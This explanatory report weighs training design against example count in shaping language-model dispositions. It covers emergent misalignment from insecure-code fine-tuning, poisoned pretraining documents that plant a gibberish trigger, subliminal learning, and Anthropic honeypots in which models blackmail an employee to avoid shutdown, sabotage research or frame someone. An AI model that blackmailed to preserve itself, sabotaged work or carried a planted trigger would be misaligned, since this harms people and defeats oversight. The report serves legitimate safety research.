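# Training design versus sample count in shaping a language model's dispositions

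## What do "training design", "sample count" and "disposition" mean?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text. Its developers train it on examples, and the trained model has tendencies as well as skills. For example, it may tend to flatter users, cover up its mistakes or refuse harmful requests. Such a tendency is a disposition if it holds across many situations, including ones unlike those in training.

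Two features of the training examples could shape a model's dispositions. Sample count is the number of distinct examples. Training design is everything else about them: their content, variety and order, the text around them, the stage of training at which they appear and, where the model learns from rewards, the setting in which it earns those rewards. A developer with a fixed budget has to trade one against the other, since the same money can pay for more examples of an existing kind or for reworking those already at hand. Experiments can test which option changes a model's dispositions more, but "amount of data" and "design" each cover several things, so researchers can easily vary one of these things while claiming to vary another.

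### How training works

A model handles text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that does come next in an example, and the size of the error is the loss. For an example with a prompt x and a response of T tokens, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, write the loss as

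L(θ) = − Σ log p_θ(y_t | x, y_<t), summed over t = 1, …, T.

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions) that determine its output. The term p_θ is the probability the model gives to the correct token y_t after the prompt and the earlier part of the response. If every correct token gets a probability near 1, the loss is near 0. The sum usually leaves out the prompt's tokens so that the model learns to produce answers rather than questions.

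Training software takes a small group of examples, called a batch, and calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the loss on that batch. It then applies those changes to all the parameters. This is one gradient update, and a training run is a long series of them. The updates make particular responses more probable, and the model's behaviour on other inputs, including how honest it is, changes as a side effect.

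Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous amount of internet text and acquires most of its knowledge. Midtraining continues on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection, often to strengthen particular skills. Post-training turns the model into an assistant, using two techniques. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, a grader scores them, and the updates make high-scoring responses more likely. The learning is on-policy when the rewarded responses come from the current model.

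The two techniques give the model very different amounts of information per example. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, point out that an example response carries a rich signal in every token, while reinforcement learning supplies a single number, the reward. Counts of examples are therefore comparable only within a technique.

### Dispositions and their measurement

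*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. This report uses "disposition" to mean the same thing as "propensity". A system can have a capability without tending to use it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns staff to tasks. It may be fully able to find the best allocation and still produce poor ones because it favours workers of a certain age or gender.

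They also give the difference a mathematical form. Tests of ability usually assume that more ability never hurts, so the chance of success on a task rises steadily:

P(success) = σ(a(c − b)),

where c is the system's capability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the rise and σ an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A disposition can fail a task from either side. Offered $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500, a reckless agent takes the long shot and a timid one takes the $10, and both miss the option with the highest expected value, $15. So Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves:

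P(success) = A · σ(a(d − l)) · σ(a(u − d)).

The disposition d now has to lie between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and A scales the peak to 1. Changing the instructions in the prompt moved models up and down four dimensions, including risk aversion. Estimates of d from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks.

Romero and colleagues extend this new approach to 28 propensities, using test items that a language model wrote. A second model, which was not shown the intended limits, judged which limits each item implied. It identified both limits exactly for 30.5% of 8,374 items and came within one level on a seven-level scale for 83.2%. This agreement is tolerable, but it concerns the test items, before any system is measured.

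Most experiments on dispositions use a simpler measure, the percentage of responses that show the behaviour. The easiest way to get this percentage is to give the model open-ended questions and have a second model, the judge, score the answers against written criteria. The result therefore depends partly on the judge and its cut-off. Moral dilemmas go further in one respect, because the model has to choose between two conflicting values. But a model that describes the right choice may not make it when it has tools and a task. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues make this criticism of much existing testing, in which systems say what they would do but their answers have no consequences. They add that a single percentage depends on the mix of situations in the test, and that hard situations can make incompetence look like bad character.

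Honeypot evaluations put the model in a situation where it could misbehave. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the ones used by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which give the model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. In one, the model is an organisation's email agent and is about to be shut down, and the inbox reveals that the employee responsible for the shutdown is having an affair. The evaluation measures how often the model blackmails the employee. Others give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Even in these evaluations, the rate of misbehaviour depends on details of the scenario. In one about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less often when the AI in the story was named Claude than when it had another name.

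The most important tests of a disposition are out of distribution, meaning unlike the training examples. A tendency that appears only in familiar situations is a habit tied to those situations, not a disposition. There is also a practical reason, which is that training on scenarios that resemble a test can improve the test score without much improving behaviour elsewhere. When Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained on scenarios built like the honeypots, misbehaviour on the honeypots fell, but scores on a separate automated audit did not improve. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from those scenarios it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

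### Four quantities that people call "amount of data"

The first quantity is the number of distinct examples, which is the sample count. Tokens measure the length of text on which the model trains. Passes, or epochs, say how many times the run goes through the whole set. Updates are the parameter changes, and they follow from the rest:

updates = distinct examples × passes ÷ batch size.

Training on 6,000 examples for one pass, in batches of four, takes 1,500 updates. A second pass brings this to 3,000 without adding any new examples. Sample count is commonly confounded with the number of updates. If a researcher trains one model on 1,000 examples and another on 10,000, with one pass each and the same batch size, the second model gets ten times as many examples and ten times as many updates, so any difference between the models may come from either.

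Datasets with the same number of examples can differ just as widely in token count. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a study from the company Baseten, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned models for one pass on each of four datasets of 5,000 examples. The number of trained tokens per example, or token load, differed across the datasets by a factor of 18 to 23. Token load accounted for about 60% of the variation in final loss within each of two model families, while the loss before training accounted for only 1 to 2%. With only four datasets, the effect of token load is hard to separate from the effects of their other differences.

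Fresh examples and repeated passes also need to be distinguished. Kopiczko and colleagues trained models on long worked solutions, trading fresh examples for repeated passes while keeping the number of updates at 51,200. A seven-billion-parameter model scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on mathematics and science tests after 128 passes through 400 examples than after one pass through 51,200. O'Neill and colleagues found no such benefit from repetition on their business tasks. After about two passes, the loss on held-out examples worsened, judged quality did not improve and general instruction-following declined.

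The two studies agree more than their advice suggests. In the reasoning experiments, too, repetition kept raising the loss on held-out examples while improving test scores. Neither study measured a disposition, but their results make it unsafe to assume that a finding about "more data" in one of the four quantities applies to the others.

### Five parts of training design

Content is what the examples consist of, including how much they vary. Kutasov and colleagues changed content by having Claude rewrite the responses in a dataset to agree more closely with Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Such a change can leave the number of examples the same, but the number of tokens rarely stays the same.

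Order is the sequence in which the same examples reach the model. A developer with one set of harmful and one set of harmless conversations can shuffle them together or train on one set and then on the other.

Context means the text around the behaviour that an example teaches. It includes the user's message and the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes a conversation. Researchers can keep a response identical and change only the user's reason for requesting it. They can also add an instruction during training and remove it afterwards.

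Timing is the stage of training at which the model sees the material. Developers usually move lessons about values earlier through synthetic document training, in which a model trains on generated articles, stories or reports that resemble pretraining text. Anthropic's researchers placed such documents about Claude's constitution before the conversational training. Timing is hard to vary on its own, because moving a lesson from post-training to an earlier stage generally means turning a conversation into a document, which also changes the content.

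The environment, which exists only in reinforcement learning, consists of the prompts, the tools, any simulated users and the rule that assigns rewards. In one of the Anthropic experiments, the researchers added tool descriptions to ordinary chat prompts and made the system prompts more varied. They didn't change the user's request, and the tools didn't help answer it.

### The emergent misalignment experiment

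One experiment has become standard in research on dispositions. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly on unrelated topics, an effect they named emergent misalignment. *Nature* published a version of the work in January 2026.

Their training set, as Wang and colleagues describe it, held 6,000 user requests for help with Python, each with a response that contained a security vulnerability. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the responses did not warn them about it. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on this set and then asked the model about other things. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise of Nazis, lies about factual questions and dangerous medical advice among the results. A control model trained on secure responses to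 the same requests showed no broad misalignment, and neither did a second control in which the users gave a harmless reason for wanting insecure code.

The test is simple enough for other groups to reuse. It consists of eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly or what the model would wish for. Dubiński and colleagues sample 100 answers to each, have GPT-4o judge them, and exclude incoherent ones. According to a statement by Evans in The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the fine-tuned GPT-4o in the original work gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and GPT-4o without the fine-tuning never did. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment scores fell after training on the insecure code in all four model families tested (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5).

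Rates from different papers are hard to compare, however. Wang and colleagues use 44 questions and a stricter judge, which counts only malicious intent to harm or control people and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 27%, 35% and 27% for three models with narrow training in medicine, finance and sports, using 168 questions with eight answers each. The higher figures may reflect the data, the questions or the judge. A difference between two models on the same test is much easier to interpret.

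There is also a dispute over what the instrument detects. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports an attempt to repeat the experiment. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the fine-tuned GPT-4o proposed mandatory kindness and a worldwide network of "empathy centers". The original GPT-4o is unlikely to have given this answer, but the answer is not malicious. On this view, fine-tuning makes the model less cautious without changing its values.

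One result from Wang and colleagues is evidence against that view as a full explanation. They tested a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. It scored 7% on their misalignment test because of failures in a few narrow areas, and it showed no general malice. It became broadly misaligned, much like the ordinary version, only after fine-tuning on incorrect advice, so a missing filter alone did not produce the pattern. The post still gives a good reason to read the answers behind a rate, as Wang and colleagues did by hand for every model they called misaligned.

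A low score can also be misleading. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with harmless conversations and trained GPT-4o on the mixture. The share of misaligned answers to the standard questions stayed below 0.4%, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. When they added a system prompt telling the model to write its answer as a Python string, the share rose to 25% for the model trained on 90% insecure code. For GPT-4.1, the share was at most 2.1% without the system prompt and 43.3% with it. The disposition had become conditional on a cue from training. Measuring a disposition therefore requires unfamiliar questions, but also some that resemble the training data, because otherwise a behaviour that has become conditional may be mistaken for one that is gone.

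Averages can also mislead. As the share of insecure code increased, misalignment on some questions peaked and then declined, while the average over all eight questions kept rising. Dubiński and colleagues checked this with six training runs that differed only in their seed, the number that determines a run's random choices, and found that the decline was too large to be due to chance.

### Three readings of "matters as much"

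Let D(n, e) be the rate of some behaviour after training on n distinct examples under design e. The claim that design matters as much as sample count can mean at least three things.

On the plainest reading, the two have effects of equal size over realistic ranges. This means comparing how much D changes when n goes from the smallest to the largest number a developer would consider with how much it changes when e goes from one plausible design to another. The weakness of this reading is that the result depends on which ranges count as realistic. If D moves quickly over the first thousand examples and slowly after that, a study that varies n from 100 to 1,000 will find a large effect of quantity, while one that varies it from 10,000 to 20,000 will find almost none, and both results will be correct for their range. Similarly, a researcher can make any improvement in design look large by starting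 from a poor enough one.

A second reading turns the effect of design into an amount of data. The data-efficiency ratio is the number k for which

D(kn, old) = D(n, new).

If k is 10, the old design needs ten times as many examples to match the new one's result. If k is 1, changing the design has gained nothing. The ratio is useful because developers can work out what the extra examples would cost, but it applies to one n and one behaviour and may be quite different for others.

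Kutasov and colleagues report a 28-fold gain in token efficiency. Training on about 85 million tokens of staged dilemmas reduced the misalignment rate on their honeypots to roughly 1%, and training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advises a user on an ethical problem did the same. The ratio in examples would also be 28 only if the advice conversations were as long as the staged dilemmas, which averaged about 3,000 tokens each, judging by a smaller set of 10,000 transcripts totaling 30 million tokens.

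The strongest reading is that design has an effect that more data does not erase, so the gap between D(n, old) and D(n, new) persists however large n becomes. The second reading does not guarantee this. A new design may need a tenth of the data and still eventually produce the same disposition as the old one, in which case a developer with enough examples could ignore the new design.

The two readings meet at the point where k becomes undefined. Suppose the behaviour is harmful, and under the old design its rate falls with more examples but levels off at 10%. If the new design reaches 3% with 1,000 examples, no multiple of 1,000 will bring the old design to 3%, so k has no value. It may have had one at a smaller n, where the new design's rate was still 15%. As the new design's rate falls towards 10%, k grows without limit, and below 10% it is undefined.

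Small measurement errors can greatly distort k near the floor, where the old design's curve is almost flat. There, a tenfold increase in data may lower the rate by only one percentage point, so an error of one point in D can change k by a factor of ten. A very large k may therefore mean that the new design is very efficient, or only that the old one had nearly stopped improving.

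## How much does the number of examples matter by itself?

For a fixed design e, how much the number of examples matters depends on where the curve D(n, e) flattens. In most experiments on emergent misalignment, the curve is steep up to a few hundred examples and nearly flat after that.

LIMA, a 2023 study by Chunting Zhou and colleagues, popularized the idea that a small training set might be enough. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompt-response pairs, without reinforcement learning, and human judges often liked its answers as much as those of assistants with far more post-training. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and ability in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style to use with people.

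LIMA was mostly about the quality of answers. Researchers have since found that even smaller sets than LIMA's can improve or worsen a model's dispositions, and that two sets of the same size from the same source can have very different effects.

### The same data in smaller and larger amounts

The cleanest test of sample count comes from Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They fine-tuned OLMo 3, an open seven-billion-parameter model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice that Wang and colleagues had generated. After one pass through the data, about 45% of the model's answers to a set of general test questions were misaligned. They then trained the model on filtered subsets of the data, with 12 runs for each subset to average out chance.

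Removing a random 20% of the examples made almost no difference. Training on a random 5% (295 examples) produced slightly more misalignment than training on all 5,900. So using twenty times as many examples did not strengthen the disposition and may have slightly weakened it.

A single pass through 1% of the data, or 59 examples, was too little to cause much misalignment. This may be because there were too few updates, rather than too few examples. In batches of 16, 59 examples give only four updates, and the training schedule increases the size of the updates gradually over the first ten. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the examples to match the number of updates in the full run, the 59 most influential ones (by a ranking explained below) recovered most of the misalignment, while the 59 least influential barely raised it.

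Researchers often assume that they need much more data than this. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark for emergent misalignment, requires at least 4,000 examples per dataset so that a weak result is less likely to come from a shortage of data. This is a sensible precaution for an unfamiliar dataset, since nobody knows in advance when adding examples will stop making much difference. For the career advice, though, 4,000 examples is more than ten times what was necessary.

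### Number and share

All the examples in those experiments were harmful. Real training sets are mixtures, with h harmful examples and g harmless ones, so the harmful share is h/(h + g). Studies of mixtures usually focus on this share. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025), for instance, examines what proportion of incorrect data a model can tolerate in coding, finance, health and law. But the share changes only when h or g changes, and the effect depends on which one does.

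Wang and colleagues fixed the total at 6,000 examples and varied the proportion of incorrect ones. With health advice, GPT-4o became mildly misaligned when 25% of the answers (1,500) were incorrect. With code, it took 75% (4,500). The threshold thus depends heavily on the content. It is also hard to interpret, because every added incorrect example replaced a correct one. The model may have needed 1,500 incorrect health answers to become misaligned, or 4,500 correct ones may have been too few to prevent it. The career-advice results support the second explanation, since 295 bad examples were enough to cause misalignment when there were no good ones, though the two experiments used different models. The low misalignment scores at smaller proportions may also be misleading, as they were in the mixtures of Dubiński and colleagues.

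Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, 2026) kept the harmful data constant and added harmless data. They fine-tuned two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on 5,400 examples of subtly bad advice about law, medicine or security. They spread harmless requests and answers from a general dataset evenly among these examples, in amounts from 1% to 50% of the harmful data. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

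| Harmless examples added | 7B, legal | 7B, medical | 7B, security | 32B, legal | 32B, medical | 32B, security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 19.8 | 26.3 | 40.8 | 35.4 | 40.8 |
| 54 (1%) | 12.4 | 12.7 | 13.9 | 29.6 | 26.8 | 26.1 |
| 270 (5%) | 2.3 | 4.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 11.3 | 5.3 |
| 1,080 (20%) | 0.7 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 2,700 (50%) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

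Most of the reduction came from the first 270 harmless examples. In the smaller model with legal data, they lowered the rate by 23 percentage points, and the next 2,430 lowered it by less than two. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences near the bottom of the table mean little, but the overall pattern is the same in all six columns.

The harmless examples prevented the harmful behaviour from spreading but barely reduced it on legal questions. With 270 of them in the mixture, the smaller model still gave harmful answers to 21% of legal questions, compared with 23% without them. At 1,080 harmless examples, a third of the legal model's answers to the general questions were incoherent, up from 23%. Incoherent answers do not count as misaligned, so this could explain part of the later decline in misalignment, but not the big drop at 270 examples, where incoherence was slightly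 lower than at the start.

A similarly structured experiment on planted documents had the opposite result. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions reported that they had pretrained models of several sizes from scratch. They had planted documents in the training text that taught the models to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. The larger models were trained on far more ordinary text, so the planted documents made up a much smaller share of their training data. Yet roughly the same number of planted documents, a few hundred, was enough to teach the behavior at every size.

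In both experiments h stayed fixed while g grew. Extra harmless data nearly eliminated the effect in the Qwen experiment but barely changed it in the experiment with planted documents. This is probably because ordinary documents don't contain the special phrase, so they don't contradict what the planted ones teach. The harmless conversations in the Qwen experiment do show the model answering ordinary questions well, and those are the kind used in the test. If this is right, the share of harmful examples matters when harmful and harmless examples teach different responses to the same kind of prompt. Otherwise the absolute number matters. Producing gibberish after one phrase is also much narrower than a disposition, so the constant number of planted documents may not carry over to traits such as honesty.

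### A few examples after many

A small number of examples can also reverse a disposition that a much larger set has produced. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained it on secure code. After 35 updates of four examples each, misalignment had fallen to 0.1%. That makes 140 examples, although the paper gives the number as 120 in one place and 200 in another. Training the model instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced misalignment to 0.5%.

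These 140 examples achieved more than 1,500 examples of secure code did in the mixture, where they made up a quarter of the data but did not prevent mild misalignment. The harmful code was similar in both cases, so the number of good examples can't explain the difference. The 140 examples probably worked better because they came last.

The repair was incomplete. On a wider range of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 updates, and the model trained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues also caution that other forms of misalignment may be harder to reverse.

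It is hard to know how much good training a commercial model has had before such an experiment begins. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, avoided this problem by building an artificial world in which they controlled every stage of training. Its texts are sequences of abstract items that represent ideas, and the model receives each item as a short string of meaningless tokens. Five domains determine which items appear and which items tend to follow others. There are also six tasks, each with a rule for picking the answer out of the sequence.

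Every task has two coherent answers. In one task, the first answer is the earliest item that occurs only once, and the second is the earliest item that occurs more than once. Neither answer is better, but the researchers label the first kind "aligned" and the second "misaligned", then ask how easily a model switches between them.

The researchers pretrained GPT-2 small on examples from all 30 combinations of domain and task. In this data, 40% of the examples had the aligned answer and 60% had the contrary one. For alignment, they prepared 120,000 examples from all 30 combinations, always with the aligned answer, and used about 96,000 of them in 3,000 updates of 32 examples each. Afterwards the model gave the aligned answer at least 88% of the time in every combination. They then trained it on contrary answers for ten updates of 16 examples each, all from one task in one domain.

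Those 160 examples were enough to overturn the alignment training on that task. The model gave the contrary answer 84 to 93% of the time in all five domains, including one that had almost nothing in common with the examples' domain. The effect on other tasks depended on how similar they were to this one. Contrary answers rose by 59 to 78 percentage points on the task of picking the most frequent item, while answers on another task did not change.

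So one contrary example outweighed about 600 aligned ones, at least on the trained task. But the contrary examples came last, and the model had seen contrary answers more often than aligned ones during pretraining, so it did not have to learn anything new from the 160 examples.

### Equal numbers with unequal effects

The results so far treat the examples in a dataset as interchangeable. Paulo and colleagues tested this with training data attribution, a family of methods for estimating how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. The direct approach would be to remove one example, retrain the model and see what changes, but that would take 5,900 training runs. Instead they estimated the effect of each example m with the formula

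influence of m on φ = − ∇φ(θ\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ\*, z_m).

Here φ is the behaviour, in this case giving harmful answers, and θ\* is the trained model's parameters. The gradient ∇φ is the direction in which moving the parameters would strengthen the behaviour. The gradient ∇ℓ is the direction that would increase the loss on example z_m, and the minus sign is there because training moves the parameters the opposite way. The matrix H describes how sharply the total loss curves in each direction, and its inverse corrects for that curvature. An example scores highly if learning it moves the parameters towards harmful answers. A version that needs less computation leaves out H and compares only the directions of the two gradients, and it worked almost as well.

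The scores are only estimates, so the researchers checked them by retraining. One selection of 5% of the harmful examples, which contain bad advice, gave a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while another selection of the same size gave 20%. Training on the full dataset gave about 45%. Removing the most influential 20% of the full dataset lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%.

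The effect extends across the whole ranking and doesn't depend on just a few extreme examples. When the researchers divided the ranking into tenths and trained a model on each, the top tenth produced a rate about 20 points above that of a random tenth, the bottom tenth produced one about 20 points below, and the rate changed fairly steadily in between. The scores used the test questions, so they might have been tailored to the test, but scores that used only half of the questions worked just as well on the full set.

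It is much less clear what makes an example influential. Neither its length nor the model's loss on it predicted its influence well, and WildGuard, a program that detects harmful text, captured only part of the difference in influence. Overconfident or plainly wrong advice tended to have more influence, but the correlation was moderate. Part of the gap may come from how well the model learned to give bad advice, since training on the least influential fifth of the data reduced bad advice within the trained subject from about 95% to just under 80%.

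An example's influence also depends on the model. Runs of the same model with different seeds ranked the examples similarly, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice, and some were negative for career and educational advice. So a developer can't measure each example's influence once and rely on the result for the next model.

Askin and colleagues found an even larger mismatch between number and effect in an experiment on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's harmless-looking output. They made a teacher model misaligned and fine-tuned a student, Llama 3.1 8B, on text the teacher had written. Training on 1,200 answers to questions on everyday topics raised the student's misalignment rate from 6.7% to 57.6%, whereas training on 7,500 solutions to mathematics problems, more than six times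 as many examples, raised it to only 25.6%, possibly because mathematics leaves little room for a teacher's character to show.

Careful selection can also work for harmless data, though less reliably. Kaczér and colleagues selected harmless examples that misaligned models predicted much less well than the original model did. When they mixed 270 of these into the medical data, the smaller Qwen model had a misalignment rate of 1.5%, compared with 3.1% when they used 1,080 randomly chosen examples, so the data-efficiency ratio k was greater than four. In the larger model, 270 selected examples did better than 270 random ones with the medical data but slightly worse with the legal and security data, so the ratio from one model doesn't reliably predict the ratio in another.

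### Why a few examples may be enough

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published on Anthropic's alignment blog, gives the best-known explanation for these small numbers. A language model has to learn to imitate many kinds of characters to predict human text. Post-training then brings out and refines one of them, the helpful assistant, so users are talking to something like a character in a story. On this account, a few examples of bad advice can be enough because they only have to make a different character more plausible than the assistant, rather than build a malicious disposition from nothing. The new character's other habits then appear as well.

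A simple way to formalise this is to treat fine-tuning as a choice between two characters, a helpful one and a harmful one. Each example is evidence about which of them is speaking:

log odds after n examples = log odds before + Σ log [P(example | harmful) / P(example | helpful)].

Suppose the odds against the harmful character start at a million to one, and the harmful character is 1.1 times as likely as the helpful one to produce each example. About 145 examples would then make the two characters equally likely. If the harmful character were twice as likely to produce each example, it would take about 20, and if it were only 1.01 times as likely, it would take almost 1,400. With the ratio still at 1.1, starting at a billion to one would increase the number of examples needed only from 145 to about 217. Training by gradient updates is not literally this calculation, but the sketch shows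 why the content of the examples could matter much more than their number or the amount of earlier training.

The account therefore predicts a curve that rises quickly and then levels off, because once the harmful character is firmly in place, more evidence for it changes nothing. It also predicts that reversal takes little training, since the helpful character is still available, and that equal numbers of examples can have unequal effects. All three predictions match the experiments above.

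Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Of the 2.1 million features, they identified the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The most important one is normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. When only 5% of the 6,000 training examples were incorrect, the feature was already more active, although the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. This is what one would expect if the examples gradually shift the balance between characters and the behaviour changes only when that shift passes a threshold.

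The small numbers alone do not prove the account, because other explanations predict them too. According to Kaczér and colleagues' summary, Anna Soligo and colleagues argue that becoming generally misaligned takes a smaller change to the parameters than becoming misaligned in only one subject. If so, a few examples could have broad effects whether or not the model contains anything like a character. Askin and colleagues' results also suggest that such effects do not need a character. Their artificial world contains no people or stories, yet 160 examples were enough to switch the model from one familiar kind of answer to another. The switch seems to depend on the model having already learned both kinds.

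If selection is the right explanation, a behaviour that is rare in pretraining should be harder to bring out. Askin and colleagues tested this in a larger version of their world by varying the proportion of contrary answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%. After brief training on contrary answers to a hard task, the rate of such answers elsewhere was about 7% at the lowest proportion and 15% at the highest, as selection predicts. When the training task was easy, the rate stayed between 15% and 18% at every proportion. They did not test the crucial condition, pretraining with no contrary answers at all. If a few examples could instil the disposition just as quickly in that case, that would be strong evidence against selection. A misalignment rate that kept climbing over tens of thousands of similar examples would also be evidence against it.

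The account is harder to reconcile with the differences between models in which examples matter. Models trained on much the same text should learn much the same characters, so the pieces of bad advice that suggest a bad character should be mostly the same for each model. The negative correlations for career and educational advice suggest that they often aren't, though Paulo and colleagues consider it possible that errors in the influence estimates caused these correlations.

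It is also uncertain how far the account applies to models trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning. *The persona selection model*, as posted on LessWrong, lists this among its open questions. Long training on rewards may produce behaviors that no character in the pretraining text had, and the account gives no reason to expect that a few hundred examples could instill or remove them.

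## Can better or more varied examples replace more examples?

In the career-advice experiments, training on the most influential 5% of the examples produced more misalignment than training on the whole dataset. Besides selecting examples, a developer who writes the training data can write better responses to the same scenarios or switch to a different kind of scenario. Kutasov and colleagues tried both at Anthropic and report a very large gain.

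### The same refusals, with and without reasons

The researchers started from the finding that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across the blackmail, sabotage and framing honeypots. They attribute this to its safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. When the model had to act on its own with tools, they argue, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories.

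To show the model the right behaviour in the same kind of situation, the researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios built like the honeypots. A judge model kept only the transcripts in which the assistant refused the unethical option. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 of these transcripts (30 million tokens) lowered the rate only to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the preference model, which scores responses in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, worked even worse. Kutasov and colleagues think this model was as uncertain as Claude about how to behave in such situations.

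The researchers then changed the responses by adding an instruction to Claude's system prompt while it wrote them, for example to be open about its reasoning, to oppose deception or to leave important decisions to humans. They deleted the instruction before training, so the fine-tuned model saw only the scenario and the response. The best instruction, which combined several of these themes, reduced the rate to about 3%.

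Two published transcripts show the difference. The assistants in both behave well, but only the second explains why at any length. In the first transcript, written without an instruction, an assistant that assesses damage to ships lists its goals, notes that staff have suggested sabotaging a competing system, and declines in one sentence. In the second, an assistant considers altering its performance data. It calls this falsification, concedes that the measure used to judge it is unfair, and decides to object openly through the proper channels.

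Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in a response matter more than the action. The result fits that conclusion but does not isolate the effect of the reasons, because the instructions also told Claude which values to express. A response that mentioned transparency and deference without arguing for them might have worked equally well.

The amount of data is a less likely explanation, because the two sets had 30 million and 29 million tokens. Filtering leaves datasets with different numbers of transcripts, so the researchers also repeated a subset of the measurements with every dataset cut to 8,000 transcripts. The results were similar. So the content of the responses made a large difference even when the sample count was fixed.

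Increasing the better set from 29 million to 85 million tokens also lowered the misbehaviour rate, from about 3% to about 1%. This drop of about 2 percentage points is much smaller than the 12-point drop from changing the responses, but the proportional reductions are closer, at a factor of three for the extra data and five for the new responses.

### Advice for people with a dilemma

For the next dataset, the researchers gave up on honeypots. In these conversations it is the user who faces the dilemma. The user has a reasonable goal and could reach it by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and Claude gives advice. Claude produced the data in six steps:

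1. It divided the constitution into smaller sections.
2. It invented scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes, such as a copyright dispute about AI-generated content.
3. It drafted the prompt for each scenario.
4. It reviewed the draft and rewrote it to be more realistic, for example by removing the users' habit of introducing themselves by name.
5. It answered the prompt, with an extra instruction to follow the constitution.
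6. It reread the whole conversation beside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit that section as closely as possible.

In one of the resulting conversations, a security architect for a power grid complains that automated defences need human approval before they can affect more than 10% of the network. Attackers are exploiting the delay, and the architect asks how far to raise the limit. Claude declines to name a number because it thinks engineers, managers and regulators should decide. It suggests ways to speed up the approvals and asks whether anyone has fixed the cause of an earlier accident, in which an automated response cut off 47,000 customers.

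Three million tokens of such advice reduced misbehaviour on the honeypots to about 1%. The researchers then left out one step at a time. Without the rewriting of the prompts (step 4), the rate was 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Nearly all of the benefit depended on the final rewriting of the answers (step 6), because without it the rate was 19%, barely better than the original 22%.

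### Does the 28-fold gain hold up?

The 28-fold reduction in data (from 85 million tokens to 3 million) may be due to the rewriting rather than the change of scenario. The advice answers were rewritten in step 6, while Kutasov and colleagues mention no such step for the honeypots. When both kinds of data had only the extra instruction, the rate was about 3% after training on the honeypots and 19% after training on the advice, though there was about ten times as much honeypot data. The comparison lacks a small set of honeypots with rewritten responses. If 3 million tokens of those also brought the rate down to 1%, the change to advice would have contributed nothing to this score.

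The size of the gain also depends on whether it is counted in tokens or examples. The advice conversation about the power grid, which the researchers say they picked at random, is about 800 words long, or roughly 1,100 tokens. If it is typical, the advice set holds about 2,700 conversations. The large honeypot set, at 3,000 tokens per transcript, holds about 28,000, so the gain in examples would be about tenfold. An advice set of about 2,700 conversations would also have been too small to cut to 8,000 transcripts, so the matched-size repeat probably compared only the honeypot sets and can't confirm or refute the 28-fold figure.

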